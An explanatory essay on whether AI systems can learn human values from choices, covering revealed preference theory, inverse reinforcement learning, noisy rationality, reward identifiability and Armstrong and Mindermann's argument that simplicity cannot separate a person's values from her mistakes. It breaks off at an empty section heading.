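# Inferring values from behaviour: whether preference orderings are enough for AI value learning

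## What does it mean to infer values from behaviour?

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what someone cares about from what they do. Economists have tried this with shoppers since the 1930s. AI researchers took it up later, largely because it is hard to write down in advance everything a person wants from a machine. Most methods in both fields assume that a person's choices are based on a single ranking of outcomes, from best to worst, and treat the choices as evidence of that ranking.

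Take a smoker who buys a packet of cigarettes every day and says that she wishes to quit. An AI assistant does her shopping. It has a full record of her purchases and must decide whether to keep ordering. The record fits at least four accounts of her:

- She prefers smoking. She has weighed the pleasure against the cost and the risk, and the talk of quitting is just talk.
- She gives in to temptation. She judges that quitting would be better and, at the counter, acts against that judgement.
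- She has false beliefs. She thinks, for instance, that the damage is done and that stopping now would gain her nothing.
- She wants not to want it. She has the craving and acts on it, and she would rather be someone who did not have it.

Her purchases look the same under each of these accounts, but the accounts call for different help. If she simply prefers smoking, the assistant should order the packet. If she is giving in to temptation, it might keep cigarettes out of the house, and if she is misinformed, it should tell her the facts. If she wants to be rid of the craving, she may need treatment more than a house without cigarettes. More than one account can be true of her at once.

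### Orderings and the numbers attached to them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. A preference ordering is a set of these comparisons that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitive means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C.

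Real people's preferences can violate both completeness and transitivity. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines being offered a holiday in Cork or Ayr and says he might have no feeling that relates the two, which is different from being indifferent between them. The encyclopedia illustrates a failure of transitivity with 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last.

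The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, swaps it for C, then B, then A again, and ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less. The argument only works if she keeps paying however much she has already lost.

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. If only the ranking matters, the sizes of the numbers carry no information, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 7, 1 describe the same ordering. Working out how much more a person prefers one option to another requires further evidence, usually from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. The AI methods below add utilities up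 over time, so they need numbers that measure strength of preference as well as order.

Evidence for an ordering can come from different sources. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* chapter distinguishes stated preferences, which people express, revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices, and idealised preferences, which people would hold with perfect information and judgement. The smoker's stated preference is to quit, and her revealed preference is to smoke. Her idealised preference is not yet known, because it depends on which of the four accounts is true.

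### Samuelson's proposal and the weak axiom

The idea of relying on choices alone came from the economist Paul Samuelson. Early utility theory rested on feelings of pleasure and pain, which nobody could observe. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* describes revealed preference theory as an attempt to move the study of consumers away from mental states altogether. Samuelson wrote in 1938 of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He replaced utility with the principle that a shopper who takes one basket of goods when she could have had another reveals a preference for the basket she took.

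That principle needs a consistency condition, or the revealed preferences could contradict one another. Under Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who chooses X from a menu that also contains Y never chooses Y and rejects X from any menu that contains both.

Some pairs of choices don't fit any single ranking. For example, a diner might take the apple when offered an apple or a banana, but take the banana when offered an apple, a banana or a cherry. Her first choice implies that she ranks the apple above the banana. Her second implies the opposite, since the apple was still available. Adding the cherry changed her choice even though she never took it.

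Schenone (2023) points out that a violation can mean either that the relation an analyst reads off the choices is not complete and transitive, or that it is both but still does not reproduce the choices. The diner illustrates the second case if she also takes the apple over the cherry and the banana over the cherry. When the analyst counts each fruit as at least as good as whatever she turned down for it, the result is a complete and transitive ordering, with apple and banana tied on top and cherry last. But that ordering predicts a tie on two menus where she made a definite choice.

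A violation can also be reasonable. The encyclopedia describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house when offered tea, but leaves in a hurry when offered tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his friend from the second offer.

Suppose an analyst has seen a person choose from every possible pair and trio of options, and the person always picked something. Then, as Border sets out, a complete and transitive ranking explains the choices if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom. The trios are needed because someone who takes A over B, B over C and C over A never directly reverses a choice. If the analyst saw only the pairs, her choices would satisfy the weak axiom even though no such ranking fits them. In *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, Da Silva and Bonini also distinguish between avoiding direct reversals and having one ordering.

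Economists have a finite list of a shopper's purchases and the prices she faced, not her choices from every possible menu, so they use the prices to infer which other baskets she could have bought. If she spent £20 on one basket when another would have cost £18, she could have bought the cheaper one but turned it down. In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked out what such a list must look like to fit a utility function. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state the condition in its modern form. If a chain of purchases ranks basket A at least as high as basket B, then the shopper must never have bought B at prices that made A strictly cheaper. A finite data set meets this condition if and only if it fits some utility function under which a small change to a basket could always improve it.

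These tests check only for consistency. Border gives the example of a person who is terrified of odd numbers. Offered $1 or $1,001, he takes the $1,001, but when $2 is added as an option, he takes the $2. His choices follow a complete and transitive ranking ($2, then $1,001, then $1), so they count as rational in the technical sense, though most people would find them absurd. The smoker also passes, because buying the same packet every day is highly consistent behaviour.

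Most economists never followed Samuelson in doing without mental states. According to the encyclopedia, preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. Economists now commonly treat choices as evidence of preferences that exist apart from those choices.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists came to the same problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can over time. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and a policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute a good policy for it, whereas economists put most of their effort into recovering the objective from data.

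Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) brings the economists' question into machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000) defined it as "the problem of extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour" (quoted in Gabriel, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). In outline, the learner proposes a reward function, computes what a capable agent would do under it, compares that with the observed behaviour, and adjusts the reward function until the two match.

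For the smoker, the situations might include standing at the counter with a craving, and the actions are to buy or to walk past. A reward function that highly rewards relieving the craving and slightly penalises the price leads to a policy of buying every day, which matches the record. One that heavily penalises damaged health leads to a policy of walking past, so the learner discards it.

The definition specifies optimal behaviour, and a learner that assumes this rules out temptation before looking at any data, because a person who gives in to temptation is by definition not doing what she judges best. The learner also rules out false beliefs if it assumes that she knows the consequences of her actions. Even with both assumptions, behaviour does not determine a single reward function, because many different ones can make the same behaviour optimal.

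### Allowing for noise

Nobody behaves optimally all the time, and a learner that took the word literally would find no sensible reward function for most people. The usual repair is to assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: better options are more likely, and errors are random. The probability of choosing an action a is proportional to the exponential of its value,

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a)),

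where V(a) is the value of the action to the person and β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, she takes the best option nearly every time. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the available actions makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the smoker buys on 27 days out of 30. The odds of buying are 9 to 1, and with β set to 1 the formula puts the value of buying above the value of walking past by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The learner allows for mistakes, but it treats the three days on which she did not buy as the mistakes, when by her own account those are the days she got right.

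With only two options the formula becomes simpler. Again with β at 1, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)))).

Statisticians devised the Bradley–Terry model to turn paired comparisons into scores. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 between the scores raises it to about 88%.

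Chatbot developers use this model to learn from human judgements, with the same mathematics as for purchases. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, scores every answer, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The AI Safety Book treats such rankings as a use of stated preferences, since people give them when asked. It notes the practical limit that some tasks become too complex for people to judge.

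The model also assumes that preferences form an ordering, because it gives each option a numerical score, and the order of numbers is always complete and transitive. If raters pick A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, the odds multiply from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the model must predict that they will pick A over C nine times out of ten. If the raters mostly pick C over A instead, no set of scores can match all three results. Training then settles on the scores that fit best, and the reward model still has a single ranking even though the raters' choices don't form one.

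### The claim, and three questions about it

The claim under examination has two versions. The first is that an AI system can learn what it needs to know to act on a user's behalf by interpreting her choices as noisy attempts to satisfy a single preference ordering. The second is that researchers can learn what an AI system values by interpreting its choices in the same way.

There is a good case for starting with choices. Gabriel lists several advantages of aligning an AI system with a user's revealed preferences: the system can access the data, it could respond in real time, and economists have studied the approach for decades. Inferring an AI system's own values this way raises an extra difficulty. In the encyclopedia's account, a machine's behaviour may look like choice according to a ranking, but one can then speak only of preferences "reconstructed from choice", without claiming that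 they describe a state of mind. An ordering that fits a chatbot's answers might only summarise those answers.

Whether the claim is true depends on three questions, which are easy to run together.

A preference ordering with cigarettes at the top will predict the smoker's purchase tomorrow very well. It may do worse in circumstances unlike those in the data, and Gabriel points out that the data include few emergencies, where a good prediction would matter a lot.

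Choices identify an ordering if they single out one ranking and exclude its rivals. Accurate prediction does not show that they have done this, because all four accounts of the smoker predict the same purchase. The assistant could distinguish some of these accounts if it had more evidence, such as whether she buys less after reading a leaflet on lung disease. How far such evidence can narrow the possible rankings is partly a mathematical question.

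The economist Hal Varian, in a passage that Border quotes, gave applied work on consumer demand three tasks: to test whether behaviour is consistent with preference maximisation, to recover the preferences, and to forecast behaviour at new prices. These tasks cover prediction and identification, but not authority, which is whether the preference ordering deserves to guide an AI. An economist forecasting cigarette sales doesn't need to settle that question, but an AI assistant that can order the cigarettes does.

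Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences carry much authority. People choose things that harm them because they do not know the effects, are addicted, or heavily discount the future. They also adapt to deprivation by wanting less than they otherwise might. He considers using informed preferences instead, meaning what a person would want if she were rational and had the facts. That would correct many errors, but the learner would have to filter the behaviour it observes, and it could not derive the filter from observation alone. Informed preferences could also still be harmful. Gabriel cites David Hume's view of reason, on which full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a self-destructive one. On this view, a well-informed and clear-headed smoker might keep smoking.

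## How much can choices reveal about a perfectly consistent chooser?

The smoker is a hard case because she may be acting against her own judgement or on false beliefs. Suppose instead that someone has a complete and transitive preference ordering, always acts on it, and knows what each action will lead to. This chooser's values should be the easiest to infer from choices, but a learner still can't recover all of them, and how much it misses depends on which choices it sees.

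### The case for relying on choices

A learner can observe choices even when the chooser can't explain herself. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that even a cooperative driver may find it very hard to describe her incentives. A psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse has to watch it, because the mouse can't describe its motives.

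Choices also reflect things people would leave out of a list of their values. Someone carrying a table down a hallway balances speed against the risk of scuffing the wall. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier paper on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall. The person carrying the table has never worked out a figure, but how much she slows down near the wall is evidence of what avoiding a scuff is worth to her. If asked about her values, she might mention neither speed nor the wall, and even if she mentioned both, she wouldn't have said how much of one she would give up for the other.

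The theory is mature, too. Besides the consistency tests for purchases, it includes theorems on what unlimited data of a given kind would settle.

For AI, the biggest attraction of inferring a person's reward function is that it helps in new situations. A robot that copies a person's movements in one kitchen will fail in a kitchen with a different layout. If it has learned what she was trying to achieve, it can work out new movements. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to infer a reward function instead of copying behaviour. The learner loses this advantage if it infers the wrong reward function.

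### Rank without strength

Ann and Ben both rank a beach holiday above a city break, and a city break above staying at home. Ann's utilities for the three are 1, 0.9 and 0, while Ben's are 1, 0.1 and 0. They make the same choice from every menu of holidays, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at those choices.

Suppose each of them can choose between a guaranteed city break and a coin toss between the beach and staying at home. The toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to both. Ann takes the city break, which is worth 0.9 to her, and Ben takes the toss. An assistant that knew only their shared ranking could not tell which option to book for either of them. Economists call utilities ordinal if only their order carries information, and cardinal if the gaps between them do too.

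In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when choices between gambles can measure these gaps. The experimenter offers Ann either the city break or a lottery between the beach and home, and adjusts the odds until she is indifferent, which happens when the chance of the beach is 90%.

The method requires continuity and independence as well as a complete and transitive ordering of lotteries. Continuity means that a point of indifference like Ann's exists whenever one option ranks between two others. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two lotteries, in the same proportion, never changes which of them she prefers. If her choices meet these conditions, they determine her utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

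The resulting numbers combine how much Ann likes each option with how she feels about risk. She might refuse the coin toss because she likes the city break almost as much as the beach, or because she hates taking risks. Her utility for the city break comes out at 0.9 either way.

Random errors can also reveal strength of preference. Suppose Ann and Ben are noisily rational, and the learner is given the value of β (how reliably they pick the better option), which is 5 for both. Ann then chooses the beach over the city break about 62% of the time, and Ben about 99%. With enough of these choices, the learner can recover the difference in utility between the two options for each person. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that noisy comparisons between sequences of events reveal more than error-free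 ones. They add that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning deals with choices made over time, which leave more room for rival explanations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified this problem, which they called degeneracy, and worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy.

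Their condition uses a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step from now counts for γ times as much as the same reward today. Let R list the reward in each state, let P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and let P_π hold the same probabilities under the observed policy π. As Amin and Singh restate the theorem, π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

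(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward from each state if the person keeps to her policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares her usual action with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. So her behaviour is optimal exactly when no single departure from it would leave her better off.

Setting every reward to zero always satisfies the condition. Someone who valued nothing would have no reason to avoid any policy, so no behaviour can rule this explanation out. Infinitely many other reward functions typically satisfy the condition too.

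Some of these rivals are easy to construct. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Consider a woman who can be at the gym or on her sofa. She gets a reward of 1 for each hour she stays at the gym and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. Give the gym a potential of 10 and the sofa a potential of 0. The rewards become:

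| Move | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa to gym | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay at gym | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Gym to sofa | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Stay on sofa | 0 | 0 |

The same policy is best under both reward functions, even though they look like different accounts of her values. Under R, she values being at the gym, while under R′ she values arriving, gets nothing from being there, and hates to leave. If she starts on the sofa, going to the gym and staying there is worth 9 in total under either function, and staying on the sofa is worth 0. If she starts at the gym, staying is worth 10 under R and 0 under R′, while leaving for good is worth 0 under R and −10 under R′, so staying is better by 10 under both.

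This works for any potentials because all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. The value of every plan that starts from the same state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best plan is still the best.

### What perfect and noisy behaviour identify

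Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals little beyond which policies are best. Suppose the woman can also go to a swimming pool, and she goes to the gym every day. Her choices don't show whether she prefers the pool to the sofa, which an assistant would need to know if the gym closed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that share the same best policies but rank the other policies differently. If she always picks the same one of several equally good actions, the learner cannot even identify all the best policies.

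Noisily rational behaviour reveals more about preferences than perfectly consistent behaviour does. If she occasionally skips the gym and goes to the pool three times as often as she stays on the sofa, the learner can infer that she prefers the pool to the sofa. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of behaviour determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where the learner observed it.

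The chooser's behaviour still does not fix a unique reward function. Potential shaping can change the rewards without changing the gaps in value between actions, and the frequency of errors depends only on those gaps. A learner also cannot tell how reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose the bus to the gym is late half the time. A reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late gives the bus an average reward of 0.5, and so does a reward of 0 for on time and 1 for late. The chooser catches the bus equally often under both.

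This ambiguity doesn't matter if the assistant only has to choose good actions in the same environment, with the same discount factor, because every reward function that fits her behaviour then has the same best policies. This holds only if she chooses the way the learner assumes, which people rarely do.

### When the environment changes

If the timetable changes so that the bus is always late, catching it is worth 0 under one of the two reward functions for the bus and 1 under the other. The two functions, which agreed perfectly in the old environment, now disagree as much as possible.

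Skalse and colleagues show that if an action taken in some state has different consequences in a new environment, then for any average reward it might have there, some reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly will produce it. Skalse and Abate go further, showing that if the consequences change in even one state, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure of distance allows.

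Changing the discount factor can be just as damaging. If the gym has a potential of 20 instead of 10, the shaped function rewards arriving with 18, penalises each hour at the gym by 1, and penalises leaving by 20. With γ at 0.9, she should still go and stay, because the penalties for staying forever total 10, compared with 20 for leaving. If a more patient assistant plans for her with γ at 0.99, the total for staying rises to 100, so the assistant takes her home and keeps her on the sofa. But under her real reward function, greater patience makes the gym even more attractive.

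These theorems describe what could go wrong. A learner that favours simple reward functions might still find a good one, but it would be relying on that preference to choose between functions the data cannot distinguish. The results on changed consequences also depend on letting the reward vary with the state a person ends up in. If reward depends only on her current state and action, the two accounts of the bus become the same.

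Potential shaping remains a problem even then. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies problems like that of a car that learns from drivers on a test track and must then drive in a city. To get a single reward function, the paper fixes the average reward in each state by convention. The demonstrations cannot determine which convention matches what the drivers care about, and different conventions can lead to different driving in the city.

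The same problem arises even if the smoker simply prefers smoking. Her daily purchase does not show whether she values the nicotine or the ten minutes outside with her colleagues. The difference matters when a shop offers nicotine patches, or when she begins working from home.

### Learning from several environments

Amin and Singh argue that part of this ambiguity, which they call representational unidentifiability, is superficial, and that a learner can remove much of the rest. The superficial part includes the choice of units, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. It also includes the all-zero reward function, which no evidence can exclude. The rest, experimental unidentifiability, arises because the environments observed so far have not forced the person to make a choice that would distinguish two explanations.

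They illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y slightly and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, so it must value y, and the distances indicate how much.

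Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments is enough if the experimenter can design any environment. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent stay in one state or move to another, testing many pairs at once. For every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. With 1,000 states, it would take about ten rounds to find the best state, ten more to find the worst, and seven more to place every other state to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

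Nobody can offer people gambles between the best and worst situations in their lives, and Amin and Singh accept that such complete control is unrealistic. They also tested a simulated experimenter who could only move walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5, on average, about the reward of the square it got most wrong.

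Noisy behaviour makes the task easier. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a model closely related to noisy rationality. Villin and colleagues summarise this work as showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity, apart from a constant added to every reward.

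Villin and colleagues add a way to choose which environments to show the person next. They tested it on sets of 100 random mazes with simulated experts. Choosing the most informative maze each time worked as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The program often chose mazes with no route to any goal, where the expert wandered at random. This showed that the expert placed equal value on all the squares it could reach.

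If no available environment tests some part of the reward function, more demonstrations will not correct the learner's error about that part. The experiments also used small, simple worlds and simulated experts who followed the noise formula exactly. They support the claim that varied evidence can identify an ideal chooser's values, but they did not test this with real people.

### Orderings that no reward function can express

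In the cases so far, a true reward function has existed for the learner to find. Abel and colleagues show that someone can rank her possible policies perfectly consistently even when no Markov reward function represents that ranking. In a Markov reward function, the standard kind, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. The agent may always go left, always right, always up or always down, but it may not mix directions. No Markov reward function makes those four policies better than all the others.

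A preference ordering can be complete and transitive even though no Markov reward function matches it. Suppose a decorator is equally happy with two white walls or two blue ones and dislikes a mix, and the state records which wall she is painting but not the colour of the other. Any reward function that makes both all-white and all-blue optimal must make white and blue equally good choices at each wall. One white wall and one blue wall is then optimal too, even though she dislikes that result.

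Such cases are common in small simulated environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for worlds with four states and three actions, and tested whether any reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, no such reward function existed for some of the sets.

How much this matters depends on what the state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues define both the preferences and the reward over the same fixed set of states. If the state also records the colour of the first wall, a reward for matching colours solves the decorator's problem. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes rewards that depend on history hard to learn. Another solution is to use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional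 Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of them can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies, which never choose at random.

Abel and colleagues also found tasks that some reward function can express in each of several environments, but that no single function can express in all of them. A learner could then fit a person's behaviour perfectly in one environment and need a different reward function in the next, even though what the person counts as acceptable behaviour had not changed.

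## Can behaviour separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make?

So far the learner has been given a correct model of how the person chooses, in which she takes the best option either every time or with random errors. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and nobody can give the learner a complete list of them. The learner then has to use the same behaviour to infer both what the person wants and how those wants lead to her actions.

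Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough for a learner to work out both what someone wants and the mistakes they make, unless the learner also makes further assumptions.

### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all her good sense, biases and false beliefs. A pair fits her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she follows.

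Three of the four accounts of the smoker translate directly into such pairs. If she simply prefers smoking, R favours smoking and p picks the best action. If she gives in to temptation, R favours quitting but p fails to pick the best action at the counter. If she is misinformed, R may favour good health while p relies on false beliefs about what cigarettes do. The fourth account, in which she wants to be rid of the craving, has no obvious translation because each pair contains only one reward function.

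Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by giving the learner a person's whole policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation, including those that never come up. Watching an ideal chooser in new environments removed much of the ambiguity about her rewards, but this learner can already predict everything it would see there, so watching would add no information.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

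Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

So if we know nothing about the planner, the smoker's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. She might value health, cigarettes or the colour of the packet, and for each of these, some planner would produce her behaviour.

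The same problem appears if the learner works with probabilities. To calculate how likely she would be to buy cigarettes if she valued quitting, it needs an estimate of how likely she is to give in to temptation. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether she prefers smoking or quitting and, in either case, a 10% chance that she always acts against her preference at the counter. After she buys, it puts the probability that she prefers smoking at 90%. If it had started with a 50% chance that she acts against her preference, that probability would have stayed at 50%. A thousand more purchases change neither figure, because someone who prefers smoking and acts on it buys every day, as does someone who prefers quitting but always gives in. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

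An assistant might hope to find a safe policy that does reasonably well whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt and colleagues (2017). Define the regret of a policy as the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Then for every policy π that the assistant could follow,

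max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose the assistant makes a single decision, to order the cigarettes or not, and each option has a reward between −1 and 1. Always ordering has a regret of 2 if ordering is worth −1 and not ordering is worth 1, and never ordering has a regret of 2 if the values are reversed. Under either set of values, tossing a coin earns 0 on average while the best choice earns 1, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example with two places, only one of which is rewarding. An agent that doesn't know which one it is can do no better than alternate between them, and loses half the attainable value.

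These are worst-case results that assume any reward function is possible. People don't reason that way about each other. A sensible learner would start by favouring some explanations over others, and the usual advice is to favour simple ones.

### Three simple explanations that are useless

Infinitely many formulas fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but people expect 10 next because the simplest formula predicts it. This preference for simple explanations is called Occam's razor, and in many problems it lets learners choose among explanations that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

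Taken alone, the moment when the smoker is at the counter with a craving has one state and two actions, and she buys. The table lists five pairs that fit this choice. The first three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| Explanation | Reward for buying | Reward for walking past | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Buys, whatever the rewards |
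| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower immediate reward |
| Would-be quitter who gives in | −0.5 | 0.5 | Takes the lower reward during a craving |
| The would-be quitter with both signs flipped | 0.5 | −0.5 | Takes the higher reward during a craving |

Each degenerate pair can also explain everything she does throughout her life. Under the indifferent planner, she wants nothing and acts by rote, so an assistant that maximised her reward would have no reason to prefer any action. Under the greedy planner, she always wants to do exactly what she is doing and never makes a mistake, so the assistant would copy her. Under the anti-greedy planner, she hates everything she does but always does it anyway, so the assistant would avoid everything she does.

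Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7 states that these degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit. Running the planner from the simplest fitting pair on its reward function produces her policy, so a program for that pair needs only a small addition to become a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, these lines set the reward to 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for the rest, then add an instruction to take the action with the highest reward. If the simplest pair takes a million bits of code and these conversions take at most 100 more, every degenerate pair fits into 1,000,100 bits.

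The proposition depends on the description language being reasonable, meaning that it can express these conversions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct account of the smoker and every other account takes a billion symbols. Occam's razor would then favour the correct account, but only because the inventor had given it the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

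### The flipped explanation

Proposition 8 concerns the last row of the table. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits the behaviour, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

In the table, the flip turns someone who wants to quit smoking but gives in to temptation into a contented smoker. These are two of the four accounts the assistant had to choose between, and their values are exactly opposite.

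The flipped explanation looks stranger when applied to the rest of her life. Suppose she values her health, savings and friends, usually acts sensibly, and gives in only when she has a craving. Under this explanation, she wants to be ill, poor and lonely, but she nearly always fails because she keeps cooking proper meals and ringing her friends. She succeeds only when she gives in to a craving at the counter. Nobody would believe it, but it predicts all her actions, and an assistant that acted on it would try to make her ill, poor and lonely.

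According to Proposition 8, the two explanations have comparable complexity if the language can express a change of sign briefly. Which is shorter may depend on details such as whether "take the highest" or "take the lowest" is the shorter command. Simplicity is therefore not a reliable reason to choose the true explanation over its opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if slow programs also count as complex, although for two of the degenerate pairs they have to assume that the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the pair with zero reward, and requiring a simple planner still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could then divide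 the person's situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each.

### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that they are simpler than the sensible explanation, by which Armstrong and Mindermann mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. If the sensible explanation were the simplest, Occam's razor could still pick it. Their argument therefore also needs Conjecture 9, that the sensible explanation is far from the simplest. They argue for this conjecture informally but do not prove it.

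One of their three reasons is that an explanation people would accept has to describe biases in great numerical detail. In one experiment, irrelevant information (the last digits of people's Social Security numbers) changed how much they would pay for goods. Besides knowing that this bias, called anchoring, exists, the learner has to know how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

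Another reason is that people judge rationality differently. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A judgement about someone's mistakes therefore contains information about the judge that isn't in that person's behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one.

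This doesn't settle the comparison, because the sensible explanation is complicated but so is her behaviour. If brains work by combining something like wants with something like flawed planning, the shortest program for her behaviour might combine them too, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer.

The argument may also prove too much, since similar reasoning would suggest that Occam's razor is useless in physics, and few people conclude that. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they too could put everything into the laws ("this sequence of events happens") or everything into the starting conditions.

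There are two reasons to treat the cases differently. First, a physicist who only wants predictions can use the laws and starting conditions together, so dividing them wrongly may do no harm. The assistant discards the planner and acts on the reward function alone, so it depends on the division being right. Second, the sensible explanation has to produce both the behaviour and a judgement about which parts of it are mistakes. If no short program derives that judgement from the behaviour, the explanation needs extra code to specify it.

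Under the conjecture, no such short program exists, but nobody has proved or disproved this. The flipped explanation is a stronger reason not to rely on simplicity, because it is almost as simple as the original even if the conjecture is false.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

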